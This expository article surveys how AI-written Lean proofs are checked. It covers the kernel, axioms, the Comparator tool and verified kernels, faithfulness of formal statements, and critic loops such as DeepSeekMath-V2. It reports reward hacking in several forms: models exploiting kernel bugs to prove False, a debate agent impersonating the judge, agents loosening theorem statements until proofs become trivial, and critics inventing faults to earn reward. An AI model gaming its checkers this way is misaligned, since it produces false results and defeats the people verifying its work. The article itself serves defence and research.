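An expression of type P ∧ Q ("P and Q") is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. The proof of the theorem is a function that takes such a pair, *h*, and returns its two parts in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the parts in their original order, its type would be P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, and Lean would reject the proof.

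In the proof about even numbers, `obtain` and `rw` are instructions for the elaborator, which builds a longer proof term from them. If a bug in the elaborator makes that term faulty, the kernel should reject it, so nobody has to trust the elaborator to get proofs right.

The logic must also be free of contradictions. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore also be a contradiction in set theory with those axioms, which would be a problem for mathematics beyond Lean.

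### Axioms and missing proofs

A proof that passes the kernel may still rest on assumptions. An author can declare any statement to be an axiom, and anyone who declares Fermat's Last Theorem an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the proof uses, including those it uses only through other theorems. Proofs in Mathlib rely on at most three:

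- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when objects are grouped by a relation, related objects count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick a member of any non-empty type.

The same list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gaps or additional assumptions.

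The list of axioms that Lean reports for a theorem can change even when the theorem does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a website's check of its own 26 Lean files, gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 adds a third, `Classical.choice`. The newer release finds a different proof of a library fact that the theorem needs, and that proof uses the third axiom. It is therefore better to check that every axiom is on an approved list than to expect the same list each time.

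### Why the steps need no critic

In cross-examination, the critic has to find the bad step because the judge can check only one. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step, so it no longer matters whether a critic could have found the flaw or would have reported it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of the theorem for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. A kernel would have rejected a formal version of that proof until someone filled the gap.

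AI systems still check each other in formal projects, but mostly to save time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents that wrote the company's formal proof usually checked that a lemma was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. This caught several false lemmas early. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The second agent rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation. The kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of effort looking for one.

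### Comparator

Compiling a stranger's Lean file is risky because the file can contain programs that run during compilation, and a tick on the screen may then mean very little. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 putting blue ticks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The company found the bug responsible, in a text-handling function outside the kernel, while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6.

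Comparator is a tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Someone who wants a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would use it as follows:

1. They write a *challenge* file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover sends a *solution* file with the same theorem and an actual proof.
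3. A settings file names the theorem and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
4. Comparator compiles each file in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can change, and exports the result as a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
5. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, is the same in both lists.
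6. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
7. It runs everything in the solution's list through the kernel again.

The proof fails at step 5 if the prover has replaced the natural numbers with the rationals to make the theorem trivial, or has kept the word "even" but changed its definition. However, if the challenge file itself uses the wrong number system, Comparator will pass a proof of the wrong theorem.

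The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, lists the conditions under which its verdict holds:

- The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's configuration come from a trustworthy source.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, on the same machine. Such a file could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox and export programs are installed.
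- The sandbox works, and the solution cannot break out of it. This depends on the operating system and the hardware too.
- The kernel is correct.
- The user is not running Comparator from an account with special privileges.

A careful user can take care of most of these, but has to rely on other people's software for the sandbox and the kernel.

Some challenges also leave a definition open, and a solution can then pass without answering the question. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to supply a statement *S* and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to *S*. The intended *S* is "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Lean's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every definition a solver fills in.

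### What a second kernel adds

Comparator can also run the proof through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. A false proof then has to get past both programs, so it fails if either one is correct.

Two programs written separately are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof by accident. But someone who knows of a different bug in each can design one proof that exploits both, as happened in July 2026.

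### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle, a rival proof checker that he co-wrote and that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

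The fullest account is *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and reported the bug. Anyone with a proof of `False` can prove any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The cause was a missing check in the kernel's handling of one complicated kind of data type.

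According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug could be exploited even when people used Comparator alone, because it relied on the same faulty kernel.

nanoda did not have this bug. However, a week-old copy of it also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its users had reported and fixed just before. The disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly let through. The up-to-date version did not have that second hole. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, but only if people keep both kernels current.

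It is unclear how one file came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models able to find them had just become available.

A milder bug had become known a few days earlier. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, says Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It too allowed a proof of `False`, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has cruder ways to fake a result, which is why people should use Comparator for untrusted proofs. The Collatz bug was more serious because exporting the proof to a separate process did not prevent it.

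So the kernel's check in July was not conclusive. A proof that the kernel accepts can still be wrong if it exploits a bug in the kernel, and the prover may be better at finding such bugs than the kernel's maintainers.

### Who finds the next bug?

De Moura warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. In the debate experiments, Alice learned to impersonate the judge when this raised her reward. If a company rewards a model each time Lean accepts its proof, finding a bug in Lean's kernel earns the model more reward than proving any theorem, because the bug works on every problem.

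AI systems found more bugs after July. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used a model specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel, which led the developers to make six fixes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes only one of the six as a soundness bug that affected users of Comparator, and nanoda caught all the mistakes. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more routes to a proof of `False`, which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. This time nanoda accepted one of the false proofs as well.

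People had asked for these searches. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. That was still true in December, but it is weak reassurance about future models, which will be better at finding bugs and may have more to gain from them.

One response is to make kernels smaller. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and blames the use of proof terms. In an older design, which goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s, the kernel keeps no proof terms. Only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", and only by applying a rule of logic. Paulson regards proof terms as a burdensome backup that fails when needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel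 had let through.

Two days later, de Moura's account of Selsam's first search described several such cases, though they came from deliberate testing, not published theorems. Proof terms also have an advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out. Because they remain available, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel after a bug is found. The Lean developers do accept that the kernel is too complicated and have begun to simplify it.

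Another response is to check proofs with more kernels. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where developers test their checkers. The tests include proofs that exploited past bugs. The 36 checkers give less protection than 36 independent ones would, because they can share mistakes. For example, lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and had inherited the Collatz bug.

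A more thorough remedy is to prove that a kernel is correct. In late July, Breitner first asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. That checker was too slow for practical use, but it led to con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets. `False` has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, as long as the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

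De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with fewer instructions than the official kernel. A bug in its compiler could still make it go wrong. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, carries out the same algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof would now probably need matching faults in two unrelated compilers. Since October, users have been able to recheck a project with one command, using the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron.

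The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A bug in that kernel would undermine con-leche only if the proof relied on the bug, and people can check the proof with other kernels too. So although this use of the official kernel looks circular, it seems much less risky than trusting a single unverified program to check every proof that an AI system submits.

### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

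After the Collatz episode, two specialists publicly bet 256 dollars on whether an AI-written proof would deceive the Lean community. One is a researcher with about eight years' experience of formal methods, who bets that it will. The other is a programmer who writes and reviews code for Mathlib, who bets that it won't. The researcher wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

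1. Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
2. The proof passes Comparator.
3. People discuss it on the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims to settle a significant question. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it there.
4. Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw may be a subtle error in how the theorem is stated, or the proof may exploit a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, in a broad sense.

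The loser pays the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

The researcher expects companies to train their models heavily on Lean, because Lean can score proofs automatically, and expects those models to cheat, as other models trained for a reward have done. Creative attacks keep appearing in computer security, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips, so the researcher doubts that reviewers will catch every trick.

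The programmer also expects AI systems to find bugs and to cheat, but thinks a cheat is hard to hide from people who can examine a proof in many ways. For instance, when someone writes the faulty definition in the Collatz file back out as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator rejects it at once. Comparator's exported list is also data, so reviewers can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it without running any of the prover's programs. The programmer worries most about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, since models can now produce 100 million lines of code.

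The Collatz disproof would not have won the bet, because reviewers, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The bet covers more than the soundness of the kernel, since the researcher can also win with a misstated theorem even if Lean is sound. But a deception that nobody discovers during the year would count as a win for the programmer.

### Thirteen million lines

Even a perfect kernel is of limited use to someone who can't run the check. After Buzzard failed to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer, he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, according to Xena. On a 96-core machine like the one he then borrowed, compiling the code from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. An eight-core computer would need about 70 hours, assuming it had enough memory and the work divided evenly.

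During the project, the agents' platform checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the theorems used in its proof were true. This could miss errors in how the theorems fit together, such as two theorems that each rely on the other. Anthropic therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project. That build would have failed if the result had used a `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib. A copy of nanoda modified for speed also accepted the proof.

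Much of the code is redundant. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and roughly a fifth of the lines are copies. The code is also hard to maintain. When Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. This affects security because projects must keep up with new versions of Lean to get fixes to its kernel.

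Most of the computing time goes to the elaborator, which works out the proof terms. The kernel's own check can be much quicker, and took half an hour for the Riemann proof. A company could therefore publish the exported proof terms along with the code. Readers could then run the terms through their own kernel and compare the statement with one they had written themselves, so they would not have to trust the company's compilation.

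But exported proofs are also becoming too large. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and acknowledges that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. At the rate the Fermat proof compiled, a billion lines would take the 96-core machine about 19 days. The Lean developers are working on a more compact export format and on *incremental* checking, in which a kernel rechecks only the parts that have changed.

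## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what the ordinary-language theorem means. A proof assistant's kernel can't certify this, because the intended meaning is in a paper or in someone's head. Someone could write that meaning down as a second formal statement and prove the two equivalent, but a person would still have to read the second statement and decide whether it is faithful.

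### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In a post on Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks right at first glance. Here it is in a slightly different but equivalent form:

```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n
```

The sign ¬ means "not" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, so the claim is that no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Lean compiles this without errors, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the fix is to assume that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive.

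Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon have noticed the error, because a false statement has no proof. Errors that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous. Suppose the author had required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive but had also mistakenly assumed that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ alone, so the statement is trivially true, and every correct kernel will accept its short proof.

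*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean project on statistical learning in which one theorem's formal statement was narrower than intended. The theorem concerned random quantities *X*ₖ whose expected value, given everything known at time *k*, is zero. The Lean version also required *X*ₖ itself to be known at time *k*. A quantity that is already known equals its expected value, so the theorem applied only when every *X*ₖ was zero. The developers fixed it by requiring *X*ₖ to be known at time *k* + 1 instead.

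A theorem can also assume its own conclusion. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) points out that Lean correctly proves that *P* implies *P*, and that an author can bundle so many properties into one assumption that the conclusion is among them.

### How much there is to read

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in two lines of Lean because Mathlib already contains everything the statement uses. Other theorems need new definitions, and the reader has to check those too. When Buzzard wrote his post in November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code that were not in Mathlib.

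Buzzard also gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of it. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines are essential because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

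A specialist who spent a minute on each of the 5,600 lines would need about 93 hours, which is tedious but possible, unlike reading the proof. The specialist needs to read only what the statement depends on, and software can help find it. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A program reduced these to 14 by leaving out those needed only for the proof.

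The reader can't skip a definition just because it has a familiar name. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists ways an AI-written file can compile without stating the theorem. One file might define `CongruentNumber` as `True`, so that the definition has no mathematical content. Another might define everything correctly but leave out all or half of the theorem.

### Code that proves a different theorem

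Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal versions were incomplete.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls even this an impressive achievement, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" may think that Lean has checked the conjecture. In a comment on Buzzard's post, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

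The mismatch can be much smaller. Another OpenAI paper, about hyperbolic groups, requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced the omission with a tool that collects the definitions behind a theorem and gives them to a language model to review. They used the tool in a preliminary review of 201 main results from 173 OpenAI projects.

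Comparator doesn't help if the challenge file is wrong. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow argued that matching a formal statement to the original is considerably harder for some theorem in a preprint than for a well-known conjecture. Many people will examine a Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, but for most of the 722 papers, the average referee would have to make the comparison alone.

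### What a critic can show

A long formal statement is hard to check against the intended theorem, but readers can often easily tell whether one of its consequences is acceptable. A critic can derive such a consequence in Lean. The kernel checks the derivation, so a reader only has to decide whether the consequence fits that theorem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has a good example for this, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. It gives three Lean versions, and all three compile:

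- The faithful version assumes that the set *K* is not empty and concludes that some point *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K*.
- Another version leaves out the assumption that *K* is not empty. A critic can refute it with the empty set, which has no points and therefore no maximum.
- In the remaining version, the conclusion is that for every *y* in *K* there is some *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). A critic can prove this in one line, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩`, by taking *x* = *y*. The proof never uses continuity or compactness, so the statement can't be the intended theorem.

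A critic can also compare two formal versions written by different systems. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so Lean can prove that the faithful version and the trivial one, which are both true, imply each other. The critic therefore has to compare their conclusions without the assumptions. For the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the trivial conclusion holds and the faithful one fails, since there is no largest value. If two versions differ in this way, at least one is wrong or the original sentence is ambiguous.

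A case from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, shows how a whole exchange might go. An AI system had to translate this textbook statement: a non-empty set of real *n* × *n* matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10 for faithfulness, and two AI judges gave it 6 and 10. A debate could have settled the disagreement as follows:

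1. The prover commits to its Lean statement. It assumes that *G* is a non-empty set of matrices, that *AB* is in *G* whenever *A* and *B* are, and that *A*⁻¹ is in *G* whenever *A* is. It concludes that the identity matrix is in *G*.
2. The critic proposes the set *G* that contains only the 2 × 2 zero matrix. The zero matrix times itself is zero, so *G* is closed under products. The zero matrix has no inverse, but Mathlib defines *A*⁻¹ to be zero whenever *A* has no inverse, so *G* also satisfies the assumption about inverses. It does not contain the identity matrix.
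3. The critic writes this argument in Lean, and the kernel accepts it. The prover can no longer deny that its formal statement is false.
4. The prover replies that its translation is still faithful. The textbook never says that the matrices are invertible, so the textbook's own sentence is false in the same way.
5. The judge receives one question: the zero matrix has no inverse, so should a set containing only the zero matrix count as "closed under inverses" in this theorem?

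Anyone who has taken a first course in linear algebra can tell that the answer is no, without knowing Lean or Mathlib's convention. The critic wins, and the prover can repair the statement by assuming that every matrix in *G* is invertible. The question put to the judge is a translation from Lean into English, so the rules should let the prover object to its wording. But a single example is much easier to translate correctly than a whole theorem.

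The Hamilton formalisation, which has nearly two million lines of Lean, used an AI "refuter" that assumed a proposed statement was false, vacuous or about the wrong cases. It wrote its counterexamples in Lean where possible, and another agent reran them before anyone changed the statement. The project's write-up warns that failure to find a counterexample is no evidence of truth. This seems too strict, because if a critic usually finds errors, its failure to find one is some evidence that the statement is correct.

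### Tests that a wrong definition can pass

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of such tests, which is part of a Google DeepMind project. The project contains 2,615 mathematical problems stated in Lean, of which 1,029 were open. Nobody can check an open problem's statement by proving it, so contributors are encouraged to add small test theorems about how each new definition should behave. There are 467 of these tests. Experts in both Lean and the subject review every contribution, and DeepMind's proof-finding system AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the conjectures. When people inspect AlphaProof's results, they mostly find misstated problems.

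By May 2026 the project had corrected 291 misstatements. At least 83 per cent were mistakes in translating a source that was accurate and explicit. In other cases the source left out a condition or was wrong. For example, attempts to formalise Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that the original question needed several extra assumptions, and the informal version changed as a result.

No finite set of examples can prove that a definition is right. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number above 1 that isn't divisible by any smaller number from 2 to 40. This definition gives the right answer for every number up to 1,680 but fails at 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Proving a general theorem about the definition is a better test. For instance, an attempt to prove this definition equivalent to Mathlib's would fail and lead to the counterexample.

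But that test relies on Mathlib's definition meaning what the critic thinks it means. Two AI systems that learned Lean from the same library may share a misunderstanding. Both might forget, for example, that *A*⁻¹ exists in Mathlib even when *A* has no inverse. Similarly, in Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing 1 by 0. Programs can search for some of the resulting errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents checkers that look for counterexamples and vacuous statements, but notes that detecting many defects requires an understanding of meaning that such tools lack.

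For Buzzard, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. With so many intricate definitions, a mistake could easily have left one of the sporadic groups off the list. The theorem would then have been false, and the proof would have failed.

It is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier. If one entry on the list were so broad that it covered every finite group, or if the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the proof would still work. An additional proof that every group on the list is simple would rule out the overly broad entry. The length of the proof is also somewhat reassuring, because someone would probably have noticed if the theorem had become trivial, but they might not have noticed if it had become only somewhat easier.

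The statement of Erdős problem 124 in DeepMind's collection contained an unintended extra assumption, which made the theorem weaker. An AI system called Aristotle proved it, and people then found that the proof did not use the extra assumption. The kernel would have accepted the proof even if it had. For this reason the project has people inspect any proof of an open conjecture before they treat the problem as solved.

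A successful proof also means less if the prover could change the definitions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that AI agents formalising a textbook often loosened statements until later lemmas became trivial to prove. Agents that inherited a wrong statement worked around it instead of fixing it. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to finish a proof and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. The definition lacked a condition, which a human expert could find and restore. Failed proofs can therefore be useful evidence, but only if somebody asks why they failed before an agent weakens the theorem.

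### How often AI systems get the statement wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had AI systems translate them into Lean without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a random sample of 59 cases, the result of this rule matched the majority view of three human reviewers 54 times.

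| System | Translations that compiled | Translations accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean, search and drafting tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% (GPT-5.2 as only judge) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% (GPT-5.2 as only judge) |

With its tools, GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled in Lean. The judges rejected 67 of them, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of those 67 were unfaithful. At least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled were therefore unfaithful.

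Lean's error messages were part of the cause. A model that keeps changing a statement until the errors disappear may end up stating a different theorem. When GPT-5.2 could read the messages and try again, but had none of the other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The number accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76.

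An AI translator may also correct mistakes that it should have kept. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts who checked the translations found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps were translated unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps. Often the student's mistake prevented the Lean code from compiling, and the system corrected the mistake without flagging it. If a company formalises a flawed paper in this way, Lean may accept a theorem that the paper does not contain.

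The newer models seem to do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the rejected translations, and the two reviewers classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge, defective textbook statements or both. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, though GPT-6.1 Sol checked each of its verdicts. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

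An old judge is bound to raise many false alarms about a better translator. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of faithful statements and wrongly accepts a share *m* of unfaithful ones, and the translator gets a share *e* wrong. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If a critic rejects 10 per cent of correct translations and misses 10 per cent of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that identify real errors depends on how often the translator is wrong. That share is 79 per cent when the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Requiring the critic to back its objections with a counterexample in Lean would avoid many of these false alarms.

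The newer models' error rate is still unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbook statements were also short and came from public sources, which the models may have seen in training. Research-level theorems with thousands of lines of new definitions are probably much harder to state correctly.

### How well AI judges find the errors

Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects. In 110 of them, the formal version did not match its source. That share is high because the researchers had searched the projects' histories for likely mistakes. Each model received the informal theorem, the Lean statement and the definitions behind it. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 per cent of cases correctly and caught 81 per cent of the mismatches. When prompted to make a more structured comparison, it caught 93 per cent, but the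 share of its objections that were false alarms rose from 12 to 28 per cent. The structured prompt is still the better choice for a company about to publish a proof, since a false alarm takes up some expert time and a missed error may end up in print.

These figures may be too favourable. The reference answers came from GPT-6 Astra, and a person decided only the cases where Astra's answer was uncertain. A misreading that Astra and the tested models shared would have counted as correct.

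Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, relied on human experts instead. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in 460 informal statements to the matching pieces of Lean code and marking every defect. People miss such defects too. For example, a well-known expert-made benchmark had translated a theorem from a linear algebra textbook for the complex numbers only, although the textbook uses **F** for either the real or the complex numbers.

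The best model in this test, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether statements were faithful with 93.1 per cent accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it identified all the defects in only 34.3 per cent of the defective statements, and in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more. One defect is enough to reject a statement, but the prover may then fix that defect and leave the others. Asking the same model again would not help much, because even with three attempts the models on average failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects.

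Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some cases, so that the theorem could be read in more than one way. Astra labelled only 28.2 per cent of these cases undecidable. It usually picked one interpretation and gave a firm verdict. When the researchers spelled out each interpretation, almost all of its verdicts were correct. A critic therefore needs the whole paper, including the conventions in its opening pages, and should report when the meaning depends on something the paper leaves open.

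A correct verdict can also come with a bad reason. Qiu and colleagues describe a cryptographic theorem whose source assumes a number system with subtraction, while the Lean version also allows some systems without it. GPT-6.1 Sol rightly rejected the Lean version but dismissed this difference, claiming that every finite system of the permitted kind can be turned into one with subtraction and division. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, are a counterexample, because 1 plus anything is 1, so nothing can be added to 1 to get 0. The model based its rejection on a separate concern about how the Lean code defined security. If that concern had been unfounded, a prover could have refuted it and won the debate with an unfaithful statement.

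## AI critics of proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

When a proof has no complete formal version, an AI critic has to read the argument as a referee would and decide whether each step follows. How the text reads is little help, because one wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can leave the rest of the argument locally valid, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out. Each later step may follow correctly from the ones before it and still depend on the wrong assertion.

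### Write, criticise, revise

Most systems that check informal proofs work in a loop:

1. A generator writes a proof.
2. A critic reads it and lists errors and gaps.
3. A reviser, often the same model as the generator, rewrites the proof to deal with them.
4. The critic reads the new version, and so on until it has no objections or the budget runs out.

In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much criticism and revision help AI systems prove theorems. They used 398 theorems from papers accepted at two 2026 conferences on theoretical computer science. Given ten separate attempts at each theorem, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort produced an accepted proof for 13.8 per cent of the theorems. A single attempt with ten rounds of criticism and revision raised this to 18.8 per cent. Revision also did better than ten separate attempts for seven of the other nine model configurations.

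A proof counted as accepted if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges passed it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs, and all ten were correct. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong ones about 6 per cent of the time. The check also did not measure how many flawed proofs the judges caught or how many sound ones they rejected.

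The judges' error rates matter because a loop stops when the critic raises no more objections, whether or not the proof is right. Suppose a problem is so hard for the generator that every version of its proof is wrong, and the critic has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw in each version. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. In practice the versions often share a flaw that the critic catches every time, which lowers this figure. But a critic accurate enough to judge a single proof may still be too weak to decide when a loop should stop.

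### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which one model learned to write proofs, criticise them and check the criticism. The researchers trained the critic first. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a random sample of the proofs. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

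The critic reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, its reward is

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A critic can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 12 and the experts gave it 0. A critic that misses this error, invents one in line 3 and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward.

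To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier, on reports graded by experts. It reads the first critic's report and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's grade for its report, so the first critic no longer gained by inventing faults. On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first critic's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second critic assigned those grades, and the first had been trained to get high grades from it.

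The generator came next. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore made it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both parts. The critic's score for the proof counts for 76 per cent of the reward. The remaining 24 per cent depends on how close the generator's own score is to the critic's and on how well its assessment holds up. If the assessment describes the proof's faults properly, the rewards are as follows:

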